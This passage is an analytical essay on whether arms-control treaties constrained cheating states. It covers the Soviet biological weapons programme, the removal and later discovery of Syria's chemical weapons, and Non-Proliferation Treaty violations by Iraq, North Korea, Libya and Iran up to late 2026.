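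The U.S. State Department is now more definite. Its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, finds that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the convention, and that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. The department uses "violation" for cases it considers settled and "concerns" for doubtful ones, including China's. Its public evidence against Russia is less conclusive than its finding. The report describes an expensive renovation of a military institute that once worked on viral weapons, Russian declarations that omit the defence ministry's sites, and buildings that no outsider may enter. A purely defensive programme run by a secretive army could look much the same. The report's classified annexes may contain better evidence, but other governments and the public cannot check it. The two countries did not discuss the matter in 2024, though Washington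 imposed sanctions on several Russian state bodies and companies connected with chemical and biological weapons.

### What the convention changed

Downs and colleagues' two crude ways of estimating what a state would have done without a treaty both suggest that this one did not restrain the Soviet programme. The programme was far larger in the 1980s than when Moscow signed. It was also larger than its earlier trend would have predicted, since it had been stagnating. Neither comparison quite settles the matter, because Soviet leaders approved the expansion while the treaty was taking shape, and the coming ban could already have led them to plan something smaller or different.

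The treaty might be one reason the Soviet Union relied on standby plants. A government that expects inspectors one day has reason to prefer a plant that could make weapons to stockpiled weapons, because the plant is easier to explain. The 1986 proposal to destroy the stocks and keep everything else follows the same logic. But living agents deteriorate in storage, so the Soviet army might have relied on standby plants even without a treaty.

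The convention's effect on secrecy is clearer. Zilinskas says that Soviet officials classified the biological programme more strictly than even the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. The weapons could not deter countries that did not know about them, and by signing the convention the Soviet Union gave up the chance to threaten anyone openly with them. But secrecy also meant that other countries would not prepare vaccines and drugs against weapons they had never heard of. The secrecy began before the convention. In 1938, when Marshal Voroshilov boasted that the Soviet Union was fully prepared to use germ weapons in reply to an enemy's, the Kremlin's civilian leaders thought it a gross indiscretion.

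Secrecy may have slowed the science too. By 1990 the programme had tested thirteen agents, but the stockpile still consisted of traditional strains, with none of the genetically engineered ones that the expansion was meant to produce. Lysenko's legacy could explain that delay just as well. The convention probably reduced what the Soviet army could do by a small amount at most.

The Soviet programme is a strong example for sceptics such as Dodge, because a closed government signed a ban and broke it for two decades while an open one complied. But their argument also requires the compliant state to have lost something by signing, and the United States lost very little. It had ended its programme more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and a Pentagon official later explained that biological weapons lacked military usefulness. It also still had nuclear weapons. By signing,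 it gave up the right to restart the programme, which it could have regained by withdrawing.

The treaty may still have made the West less alert. Zilinskas thinks all the NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack, and the danger was greatest for America's allies, because Soviet delivery systems could reach Europe but no part of the United States except Alaska. The evidence that governments neglected their defences because they trusted the treaty is weak, however. The convention allows defensive research, and American intelligence on the Soviet programme was already thin before the 1972 treaty could have made anyone complacent.

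The case is a bigger problem for Chayes and Chayes than for Dodge, because ambiguity can't excuse the programme and secrecy kept nearly all the officials who might have objected from knowing about it. Russia after 1991 fits their account a little better. Yeltsin seems to have thought that he could end the programme by decree, but his own defence ministry would not obey, whether or not he realised it.

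The Soviet violation fits the view that detection and punishment are what restrain a state that wants to cheat. The Soviet Union expected to gain from the weapons and ran little risk of discovery. It kept denying the programme even after Pasechnik had exposed it, which suggests that Soviet leaders did not greatly fear the consequences either. But the treaty provided for neither detection nor punishment, so the case can't show that they would have worked.

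Koch and colleagues, who are sceptics themselves, defend the convention for the norm it sets, and the events after 1989 give them some support. Without the convention, the Soviet programme would have been legal, because the Geneva Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, and Bush and Thatcher could only have asked Gorbachev to close it as a favour. The convention let them hold him to a promise, which probably helped to extract Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement, but the collapse of the Soviet Union and the foreign money that converted Biopreparat did more.

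Any member of the convention can accuse another of violating it, even if the accuser is violating it too. In June 2026 Russia's defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents were further evidence that Ukraine had violated the convention, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of Ukrainian laboratories where scientists had studied the germs that cause plague, anthrax and other diseases. Such research is lawful if its purpose is to protect people. For decades the Soviet Union accused the United States of using biological weapons, and Leitenberg found that every accusation was fabricated. The new charge may also be unfounded, but the convention provides no inspectors who could visit the laboratories and clear Ukraine.

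## Chemical weapons: what inspectors removed from Syria and what they missed

Unlike the biological convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Their hardest case has been Syria, whose president, Bashar al-Assad, joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes. He declared a large arsenal and let foreigners remove it, but he hid some weapons, and his forces kept using gas in the civil war.

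### Declarations, routine visits and an unused power

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Within 30 days of becoming bound by it, a state must declare all its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the stocks with the declaration and then watch the state destroy them.

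By July 2023 OPCW members had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, a result the Director-General welcomed in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). That total excludes any undeclared weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, and less than six months later Britain accused it of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent, which Russia denied.

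Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics and ink, so inspectors routinely visit civilian factories. But these inspections cover factories that the government has declared, and a government with a secret weapons plant will not declare it.

The convention addresses secret plants through challenge inspections. These can cover any site in a member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 member states vote to do so within 12 hours. To limit the risk to its security, the accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment.

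Inspectors must give a state at least 12 hours' notice before they land, and the state can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. In those five days it could move many shells elsewhere, though removing chemical traces from the walls and soil would be harder.

No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention entered into force. A member that demands one has to name the site and explain its suspicions, which may reveal how its spies work. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the weapons left the day before, the accused state will say they have cleared it. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return. Governments may still avoid building secret plants because a rival could send inspectors there, but that fear presumably fades the longer nobody demands an inspection.

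### The stockpile that Syria gave up

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) puts the deaths at roughly 1,400. The Syrian government blamed the rebels. President Obama threatened air strikes. To avert them, and under American and Russian pressure, Assad agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over his stockpile, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). Syria acceded on 14 September, and two weeks later the Security Council made the disarmament plan binding in resolution 2118.

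Syria declared about 1,230 empty munitions and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them ingredients that its army would have mixed into nerve agents shortly before use. Foreign intelligence made a much smaller declaration risky. American officials had publicly put the stockpile at about 1,000 tonnes, and the United States and Russia had agreed on an estimate before Syria submitted its figures. If Assad had declared 300 tonnes, both governments would have known he was lying, and American warships were still nearby. He could more safely omit an amount smaller than the likely error in their estimates.

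States normally destroy their chemical weapons at home. The war made that too dangerous for most of Syria's chemicals, so the Syrian army took them by road to the port of Latakia and foreign ships carried them away. The OPCW and the United Nations ran the mission together. Uzumcu (2024), the OPCW's Director-General during the mission, recalled that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into its trust fund. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, after several missed deadlines. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States dealt with most of the rest.

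Inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of all the chemicals that left Syria and all 27 production facilities it declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria's government gave up well over a thousand tonnes of material in less than a year, during a war, even though it was lying to inspectors.

### A false declaration and more gas attacks

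The inspectors soon noticed that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to compare it with samples, documents and interviews, and the team eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. Some involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or whose destruction nobody had verified. By November 2020 the OPCW had issued 86 monthly reports and held more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials without getting full answers, according to *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020). By May 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26.

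The inspectors' main obstacle was that they didn't know where to go and depended on the government they were investigating for documents, witnesses and safe passage through a war. As a result, they could tell that Syria's account was wrong but couldn't find the missing weapons. Their legal powers were less of an obstacle. In September 2013 the Executive Council had decided that they could visit any site a member linked to the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. This gave members something close to a challenge inspection without the usual procedure.

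Meanwhile the attacks continued, and from 2014 government helicopters dropped barrel bombs filled with chlorine, which waterworks use to kill germs. The convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon but lets a state keep it for peaceful purposes, so removing the declared stockpile could not have prevented these attacks. Sarin, by contrast, has almost no civilian use, so its appearance after 2014 showed that Syria had kept or made material the convention banned.

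The sarin attacks that international investigators have attributed to the Syrian government since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention all took place within two weeks in the spring of 2017. The Syrian air force attacked the village of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine in late March, and in early April a sarin bomb killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. The United States responded to Khan Shaykhun and Douma with air strikes.

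A joint team of UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. It also concluded that the sarin was most likely made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. This suggests that Assad held back part of the stock in 2013, although his chemists could have made more by the same recipe.

In Resolution 2118, the Security Council had promised to impose measures on Syria if it failed to comply, but Russia could veto them. In February 2017 Russia and China blocked sanctions over chemical attacks, and in October and November Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint team's mandate three times. Russian diplomats said the investigators were biased. In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, where no state has a veto, bypassed the Security Council by giving the inspectorate the power to name perpetrators.

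In 2020 the new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the Ltamenah attacks. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the places where it had made and stored those used at Ltamenah, and resolve the gaps in its declaration. OPCW inspectors reported that it had done none of this by the deadline. In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold any office in the organisation, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had received this penalty before, according to Newsday. The suspension probably did Assad very little harm, since by then Russia had helped him win back most of the country.

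### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel then bombed several known chemical weapons sites, which its foreign minister said was meant to keep the weapons from radicals. The bombing may have destroyed evidence. The new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa promised to cooperate, and in March 2025 the inspectors began visiting sites.

In May 2026, the OPCW still estimated that more than 100 locations, besides the 26 Syria had declared, may have played some part in the chemical weapons programme. These are leads, and some of the sites may turn out to be unrelated to the programme. By then, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that Syria might have been obliged to declare at least four of them. Samples from barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare agents. At another, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared,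 and the army opened an investigation.

The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors working with the Syrian authorities discovered dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. Statement's *OPCW Finds Undeclared Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2026) reports more than 70 munitions. Some of the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, and some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The authorities detained 18 suspects. Several had been major generals under Assad, a Syrian official told The National (2026).

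In June Syria added to its declaration another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. The Executive Council restored its voting rights by consensus on 9 July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, announced this to the Security Council on 3 September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). On 23 November a Syrian minister said the country had also destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

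The bombs were empty, which put them in the convention's category three, covering unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemical agents. Assad's forces would still have needed sarin to fill them, and no published figure shows how much they had left. It is also unclear whether the army hid the bombs in 2013 or made them later. If it hid them, the inspectors did not check the original declaration well enough. If it made them later, the inspectors missed a revived production line, which would be more worrying because they had supposedly just closed the programme down.

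Russia disputes that the weapons belonged to Assad's government. Its delegate told the Security Council in September that armed groups had controlled much of Syria during the war and that Islamic State had used chemical weapons. Islamic State did use them, and the new government has an interest in discrediting the old one. But the rebels and Islamic State had no air force, so they would have had little use for dozens of aerial bombs. The matches with munitions used in earlier attacks also point to Assad's government.

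Even with a cooperative government, 19 of the 26 issues remained open in September 2026. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration" (Flatoff). Some of the people who knew the answers have presumably died or fled, and some of the evidence lies under bombed buildings. So although the hidden bombs show that there was some concealment under Assad, part of what looked like concealment may have been poor record-keeping. Iraq, similarly, could not prove that it had destroyed weapons it no longer had.

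### How much the deal removed

| | Declared by Assad's government | Found or suspected after his fall, to November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes, all destroyed | Two warfare agents in buried barrels and a nerve-agent ingredient; no published total |
| Munitions | About 1,230, all empty | More than 70 bombs and rockets; inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August |
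| Production facilities | 27, all destroyed | One more, declared in June 2026 |
| Locations | 26 | More than 100 under suspicion |

Defenders of the 2013 deal can point to the first row. The inspectors removed most of Assad's chemicals unless he hid hundreds of tonnes, and nothing found so far suggests that he did. The deal also took the chemicals out of a country where Islamic State overran several army bases in 2014. Air strikes could not safely have done the same, because bombing a depot of nerve-agent ingredients might have poisoned people nearby or left some of the stock for looters.

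Tonnage is a poor measure of the remaining danger. Suppose Assad kept back 26 tonnes, equal to 2 per cent of what he declared. If each bomb held 200 kilograms, that would fill 130 bombs, and a single bomb killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. Syria had built its arsenal largely to deter Israel, and a war with Israel would have required far more than 26 tonnes, but the army needed only a little to terrorise a rebel town. The deal therefore probably constrained Syria's ability to fight a major chemical war much more than its ability to gas its own civilians.

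There is no agreed count of the people killed by chemical attacks after Syria joined the convention. UN and OPCW investigators found that the government's sarin and chlorine attacks had killed or injured thousands, according to L'Orient Today. The deaths after accession probably number in the hundreds. Khan Shaykhun and Douma, two of the deadliest attacks in that period, killed more than 120 people between them, and there were many smaller attacks. The Ghouta attack, before Syria joined, killed about 1,400 people in one night.

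Part of that difference may be due to the deal. After 2013 the government mostly used chlorine, which is far less lethal than sarin, and a state with a small hidden stock has reason to save it. But chlorine was cheap and its use was easy to deny, and Assad had other reasons to avoid another attack like Ghouta, including the risk of American strikes. From September 2015, Russian aircraft were also helping him win with conventional bombs. With so many factors involved, it is impossible to know how many people he would have gassed if he had kept all 1,300 tonnes.

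### Whether the deal protected Assad

Critics of the deal argue that it spared Assad's government from imminent air strikes in exchange for weapons he could do without. For the next nine months, even the countries that wanted him gone depended on him, because only his army could bring the chemicals to the port. He kept his aircraft and artillery, which killed far more Syrians than gas did, and he kept enough sarin to use again. When investigators found that his forces had used it, Russia shielded him in the Security Council, and the OPCW could do little more than suspend Syria's voting rights.

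The strength of this argument depends on what the strikes would have achieved. The Obama administration had described a limited operation to punish and deter the use of chemical weapons, and did not plan to overthrow Assad. The strikes of 2017 and 2018 were also limited, and he survived both. If the 2013 strikes had been similar, Assad gave up almost his entire declared arsenal to avoid damage to some airfields. If they would have turned the war against him, as some of his opponents hoped, the deal was very good for him. Limited damage seems more likely, but the rebels were stronger in 2013 than after Russia joined the war.

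Joining the convention did not protect Assad from attack either, since the United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018, while it was a member. Dodge's complaint that treaties disarm the honest side does not fit well here, because no other country gave up weapons in return for Syria's. Western governments did give up the chance to strike in 2013. They might have relaxed if they had believed Syria's declaration, but the inspectors had been reporting since 2014 that they could not confirm it.

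The convention was only partly responsible for what the deal removed. It had not constrained Syria for twenty years, because Syria had stayed outside it, and Assad joined because he feared an attack. But the convention supplied an organisation with trained inspectors and settled rules for counting and destroying chemical weapons. Without it, the United States and Russia would have had to set up their own inspectorate in a few weeks, while Assad still feared an attack.

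## Nuclear weapons: governments that sought the bomb as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of air strikes, long after it had built its arsenal. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran faced no such threat and had no bomb when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all four later worked in secret on nuclear weapons or the means of making them. Only North Korea is known to have built a bomb, and it first tested one after announcing that it had left the treaty.

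### The bargain and the inspectors

Under the treaty, in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology.

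That right can take a government a long way towards a bomb. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The other bomb material, plutonium, forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a chemical plant can then separate it. A member may lawfully build nearly all of these facilities as long as it declares the material and uses it peacefully.

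The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, began as a kind of bookkeeping. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and check on the next visit that the amounts still match. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Either is roughly enough for one bomb. This works well against a government that diverts material from its declared stock, but not against one that builds a secret stock.

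Before 1991 inspectors mostly looked only at what governments had declared. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, they had visited three or four buildings. Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA team there after the Gulf War, was surprised to find "a very, very large center", according to the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, an American think tank. The institute blames the agency's limited legal rights for the narrow inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* calls that belief ill-founded and says the agency's authority had never been limited to declared sites. The second view seems better, since the agency could already demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, though that right is of little use to inspectors who don't know where to look.

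PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American government laboratory, traces the reform of nuclear safeguards to three cases that arose almost together in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. South Africa had secretly built six bombs, but it dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991 and then opened its records. The reform produced the Additional Protocol of 1997, a separate agreement that each state can choose to sign. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the protocol gives inspectors more access to information and sites so that they can also look for undeclared work. A state must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, and inspectors can visit many of these places at a day's notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

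Because the Additional Protocol is voluntary, a government with something to hide can decline it. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had full safeguards agreements, and 137 of them also had the protocol in force. The agency was confident for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

A member can also leave at three months' notice. It must give its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but nobody has to accept them. The treaty does not require it to return the technology it acquired as a member. Three months is a useful warning if the state still has years of work ahead, but much less so if it already holds uranium that it could enrich to weapons grade in a few weeks.

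### Iraq

Iraq signed the treaty in July 1968, about two weeks before the coup that brought the Ba'ath party to power, and the new government ratified it the next year. There is no good evidence that either government was planning a bomb at the time. Saddam Hussein became interested in one in the 1970s, so Iraq seems to have changed its mind after joining.

In 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor outside Baghdad that it thought would supply plutonium for weapons. Iraq then put much more effort into enriching uranium secretly, and historians still disagree about whether the bombing slowed Saddam's pursuit of a bomb or sped it up. Iraq's main method used huge electromagnets, which the United States had tried in the Second World War and then abandoned as too costly. The method suited a secret program because Iraq could make many of the parts itself and foreign suppliers were not watching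 for orders of such old equipment. But it was very slow, and by the 1991 war it had produced less than a kilogram of enriched uranium, none of it close to weapons grade.

The treaty partly explains that slowness. Iraq already had highly enriched uranium in the fuel of its research reactors, perhaps enough for one bomb. Inspectors checked that fuel about twice a year, and Saddam left it alone throughout the 1980s. His government started a crash programme to extract the uranium only after he invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when he expected a war anyway, and the American-led bombing stopped that programme within months. Inspectors protected the material they knew about, but in the meantime a secret programme grew to employ thousands of people.

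After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers than the treaty did, and they found Iraq's nuclear programme and destroyed its plants. Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a Harvard seminar. Yet Iraqi officials went on behaving as if they were hiding something, even after Saddam ordered them to cooperate fully in August 1995.

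One explanation is that Saddam feared for his life. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and the offices of his security services, which had helped to hide weapons documents but also protected him from coups. An inspector who learned how his guards worked could have helped others plot against him or bomb him. The fear was reasonable. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security services, and American and British aircraft had bombed some of those services' buildings a few weeks before the reports. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security.

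Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers another explanation. Iraqi leaders had to decide how much to admit when further admissions would make other governments less willing to lift sanctions, but continued denial would keep the sanctions in place. She adds that Saddam had trouble getting his own officials to do what he wanted. The two explanations cover somewhat different behaviour. Fear of plots explains the standoffs at the palaces well, but not why Iraq withheld information about weapons it no longer had, or why officials stalled after Saddam had told them to stop.

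Obstruction of inspectors is poor evidence that a government is still arming. Iraq obstructed inspectors during the 1990s, although its nuclear programme had ended in 1991, twelve years before the 2003 invasion.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had promised it power reactors. North Korea was already building a smaller reactor at Yongbyon, well suited to making plutonium, which started up the next year. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but it took more than six years, partly because the IAEA sent it the wrong form. Without access to North Korean archives, nobody can be sure what its leaders intended, but they were at least keeping the option of a bomb open when they joined.

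Inspectors arrived in North Korea in 1992 and found within months that its declaration was false. North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. The inspectors tested this claim by taking samples from the equipment. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium that has built up since shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated at least three separations, in different years. They couldn't show how much plutonium was missing, but American intelligence later guessed that it was enough for one or two bombs.

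The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused and threatened to withdraw from the treaty, as Chen Zak notes in a study of the reformed safeguards. It gave formal notice of withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, after a crisis in which Washington considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant and stopped building two much larger reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and organised a consortium to build two power reactors of a type less suited to producing material for bombs.

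The freeze under the Agreed Framework lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished the larger reactors. American officials had estimated that those reactors could produce enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year. That estimate may have been too high, but even a third of that rate would have yielded enough for about 50 bombs in five years. When North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006, outside experts thought it had enough plutonium for fewer than a dozen. By that measure, the agreement constrained North Korea a great deal.

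North Korea was also cheating. In the second half of the 1990s it bought centrifuge technology from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had helped build his country's bomb. The Agreed Framework dealt mainly with plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to a denuclearised Korean peninsula and to remaining in the treaty. American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002 and cut off the oil. North Korea could also complain that the promised reactors, due in 2003, had barely got beyond their foundations.

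North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. It claimed the withdrawal took effect the next day, because it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Other members have never agreed on whether it legally left. In October 2006 it set off a small nuclear explosion, and it has tested five more weapons since. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), inspectors regained access in July 2007 but lost it again in April 2009.

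PNNL notes that North Korea's false declaration helped persuade the IAEA that it needed better ways of finding secret nuclear work. But the existing methods had exposed the false declaration fourteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test, and the response failed to prevent that test.

### Libya

Libya signed the treaty in 1968, under King Idris. Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the king the following year and reportedly tried to buy a bomb from China. He then ratified the treaty in 1975, apparently in part because the Soviet Union would not otherwise sell him a research reactor. If those reports are right, Gaddafi's ratification was insincere from the beginning.

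Muammar Gaddafi made little progress towards a bomb for two decades, since suppliers were wary of him and Libya had few engineers. From 1997 he tried to buy an entire nuclear weapons programme from A. Q. Khan. Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, then ordered 10,000 of a better model, as well as uranium gas. Khan's network also supplied drawings of a nuclear warhead. The IAEA detected none of it, and Libya had not signed the Additional Protocol.

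Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. In October the two countries and their allies diverted a Tripoli-bound ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts. Gaddafi renounced Libya's nuclear weapons programme in December. He let American and British teams remove the most sensitive equipment, and Libya signed the Additional Protocol the following March.

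Gaddafi gave up a nuclear programme that did not work. Most of the centrifuges he had ordered never arrived, and Libya had assembled only a few small groups of machines. American officials credited the invasion of Iraq for his decision, but he had also been trying for years to escape the sanctions that followed the Lockerbie airliner bombing. The treaty probably helped keep him away from legitimate suppliers, which left him dependent on a smuggler whose network Western intelligence had penetrated.

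### Iran

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah, who had no known weapons programme at the time, although he may later have wanted the option of one. The Islamic Republic that replaced him in 1979 remained bound by the treaty. In 1985, during its war with Iraq, it began secret work on centrifuges, and it soon bought designs and parts from Khan.

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's programme in August 2002 by naming two secret sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran's safeguards arrangements then required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation. But inspectors soon established that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations by importing and processing uranium for years without telling them.

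US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran had a coordinated weapons programme and halted it in about 2003, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US and Iran Finesse Issue of IAEA's Nuclear Probes, for Now*. Iran denies having had such a programme. The halt came soon after the exposure of Natanz and the American invasion of Iraq, so the influence of inspectors is hard to separate from that of the fear of attack. Enrichment continued, with pauses, and the Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006.

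In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that lifted most sanctions in return. The deal went well beyond ordinary safeguards, with inspectors monitoring uranium mills and centrifuge workshops as well as enrichment plants, so a secret plant would have needed its own secret supply of uranium and machines. Iran also began applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

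| | Before the deal | While both sides kept it | June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest enrichment | About 20% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | At most 300 kg | Over 9,000 kg |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,000, of which 5,060 enriched uranium | About 20,000, many of them faster models |
| Inspections | Ordinary safeguards | Additional Protocol and continuous monitoring | Ordinary safeguards, with gaps |

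President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then exceeded them one by one. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent two months later.

Few arms-control agreements can be compared as clearly with the periods before and after them as the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Iran's enriched uranium figures moved in step with the deal, which is good evidence that it constrained Iran. Critics say that many of the limits were due to expire after ten or fifteen years and that Iran was only waiting. Iran had certainly kept the records of its old weapons work, which Israel says it seized from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. But even if Iran was waiting, 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium left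 it much further from a bomb than several bombs' worth of nearly weapons-grade material would have.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed for more than six years to answer questions about suspected undeclared work. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. Reuters reported that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

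Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA "cannot provide any information" on the stockpile's size or whereabouts, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* treats the stockpile as one of the main problems for any new deal. That amount contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran would still have to enrich the uranium further and build the weapons, but reaching 60 per cent is most of the enrichment work.

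Centrifuges are missing too. Some probably survived the bombing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began. Inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

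The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* that a memorandum in June halted the war and allowed 60 days to negotiate a nuclear deal, but the time ran out in August without one. She saw no concerted Iranian effort to rebuild the programme. She also notes press reports that, according to Israeli intelligence, Iran may have moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a deep underground site near Natanz that the IAEA has never inspected.

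In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. China and Russia, which both have a veto on the Security Council, were among those opposed. In the following quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, Murphy reported on 19 November. Talks with Washington had stalled by then over Iran's uranium stock, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), and Iran insists it will not leave the country. On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said deputies were ready to pass an emergency law on leaving the treaty, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported.

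In late 2026 Iran is still a member of the treaty and has no known bomb, but outsiders know less about its programme than they did before the strikes. It may be refusing to admit inspectors because it is hiding uranium for a weapon, or because it doesn't want the two governments that have bombed it twice to learn what survived. Iraq's record is a reason not to assume the first explanation.

### How many members cheated

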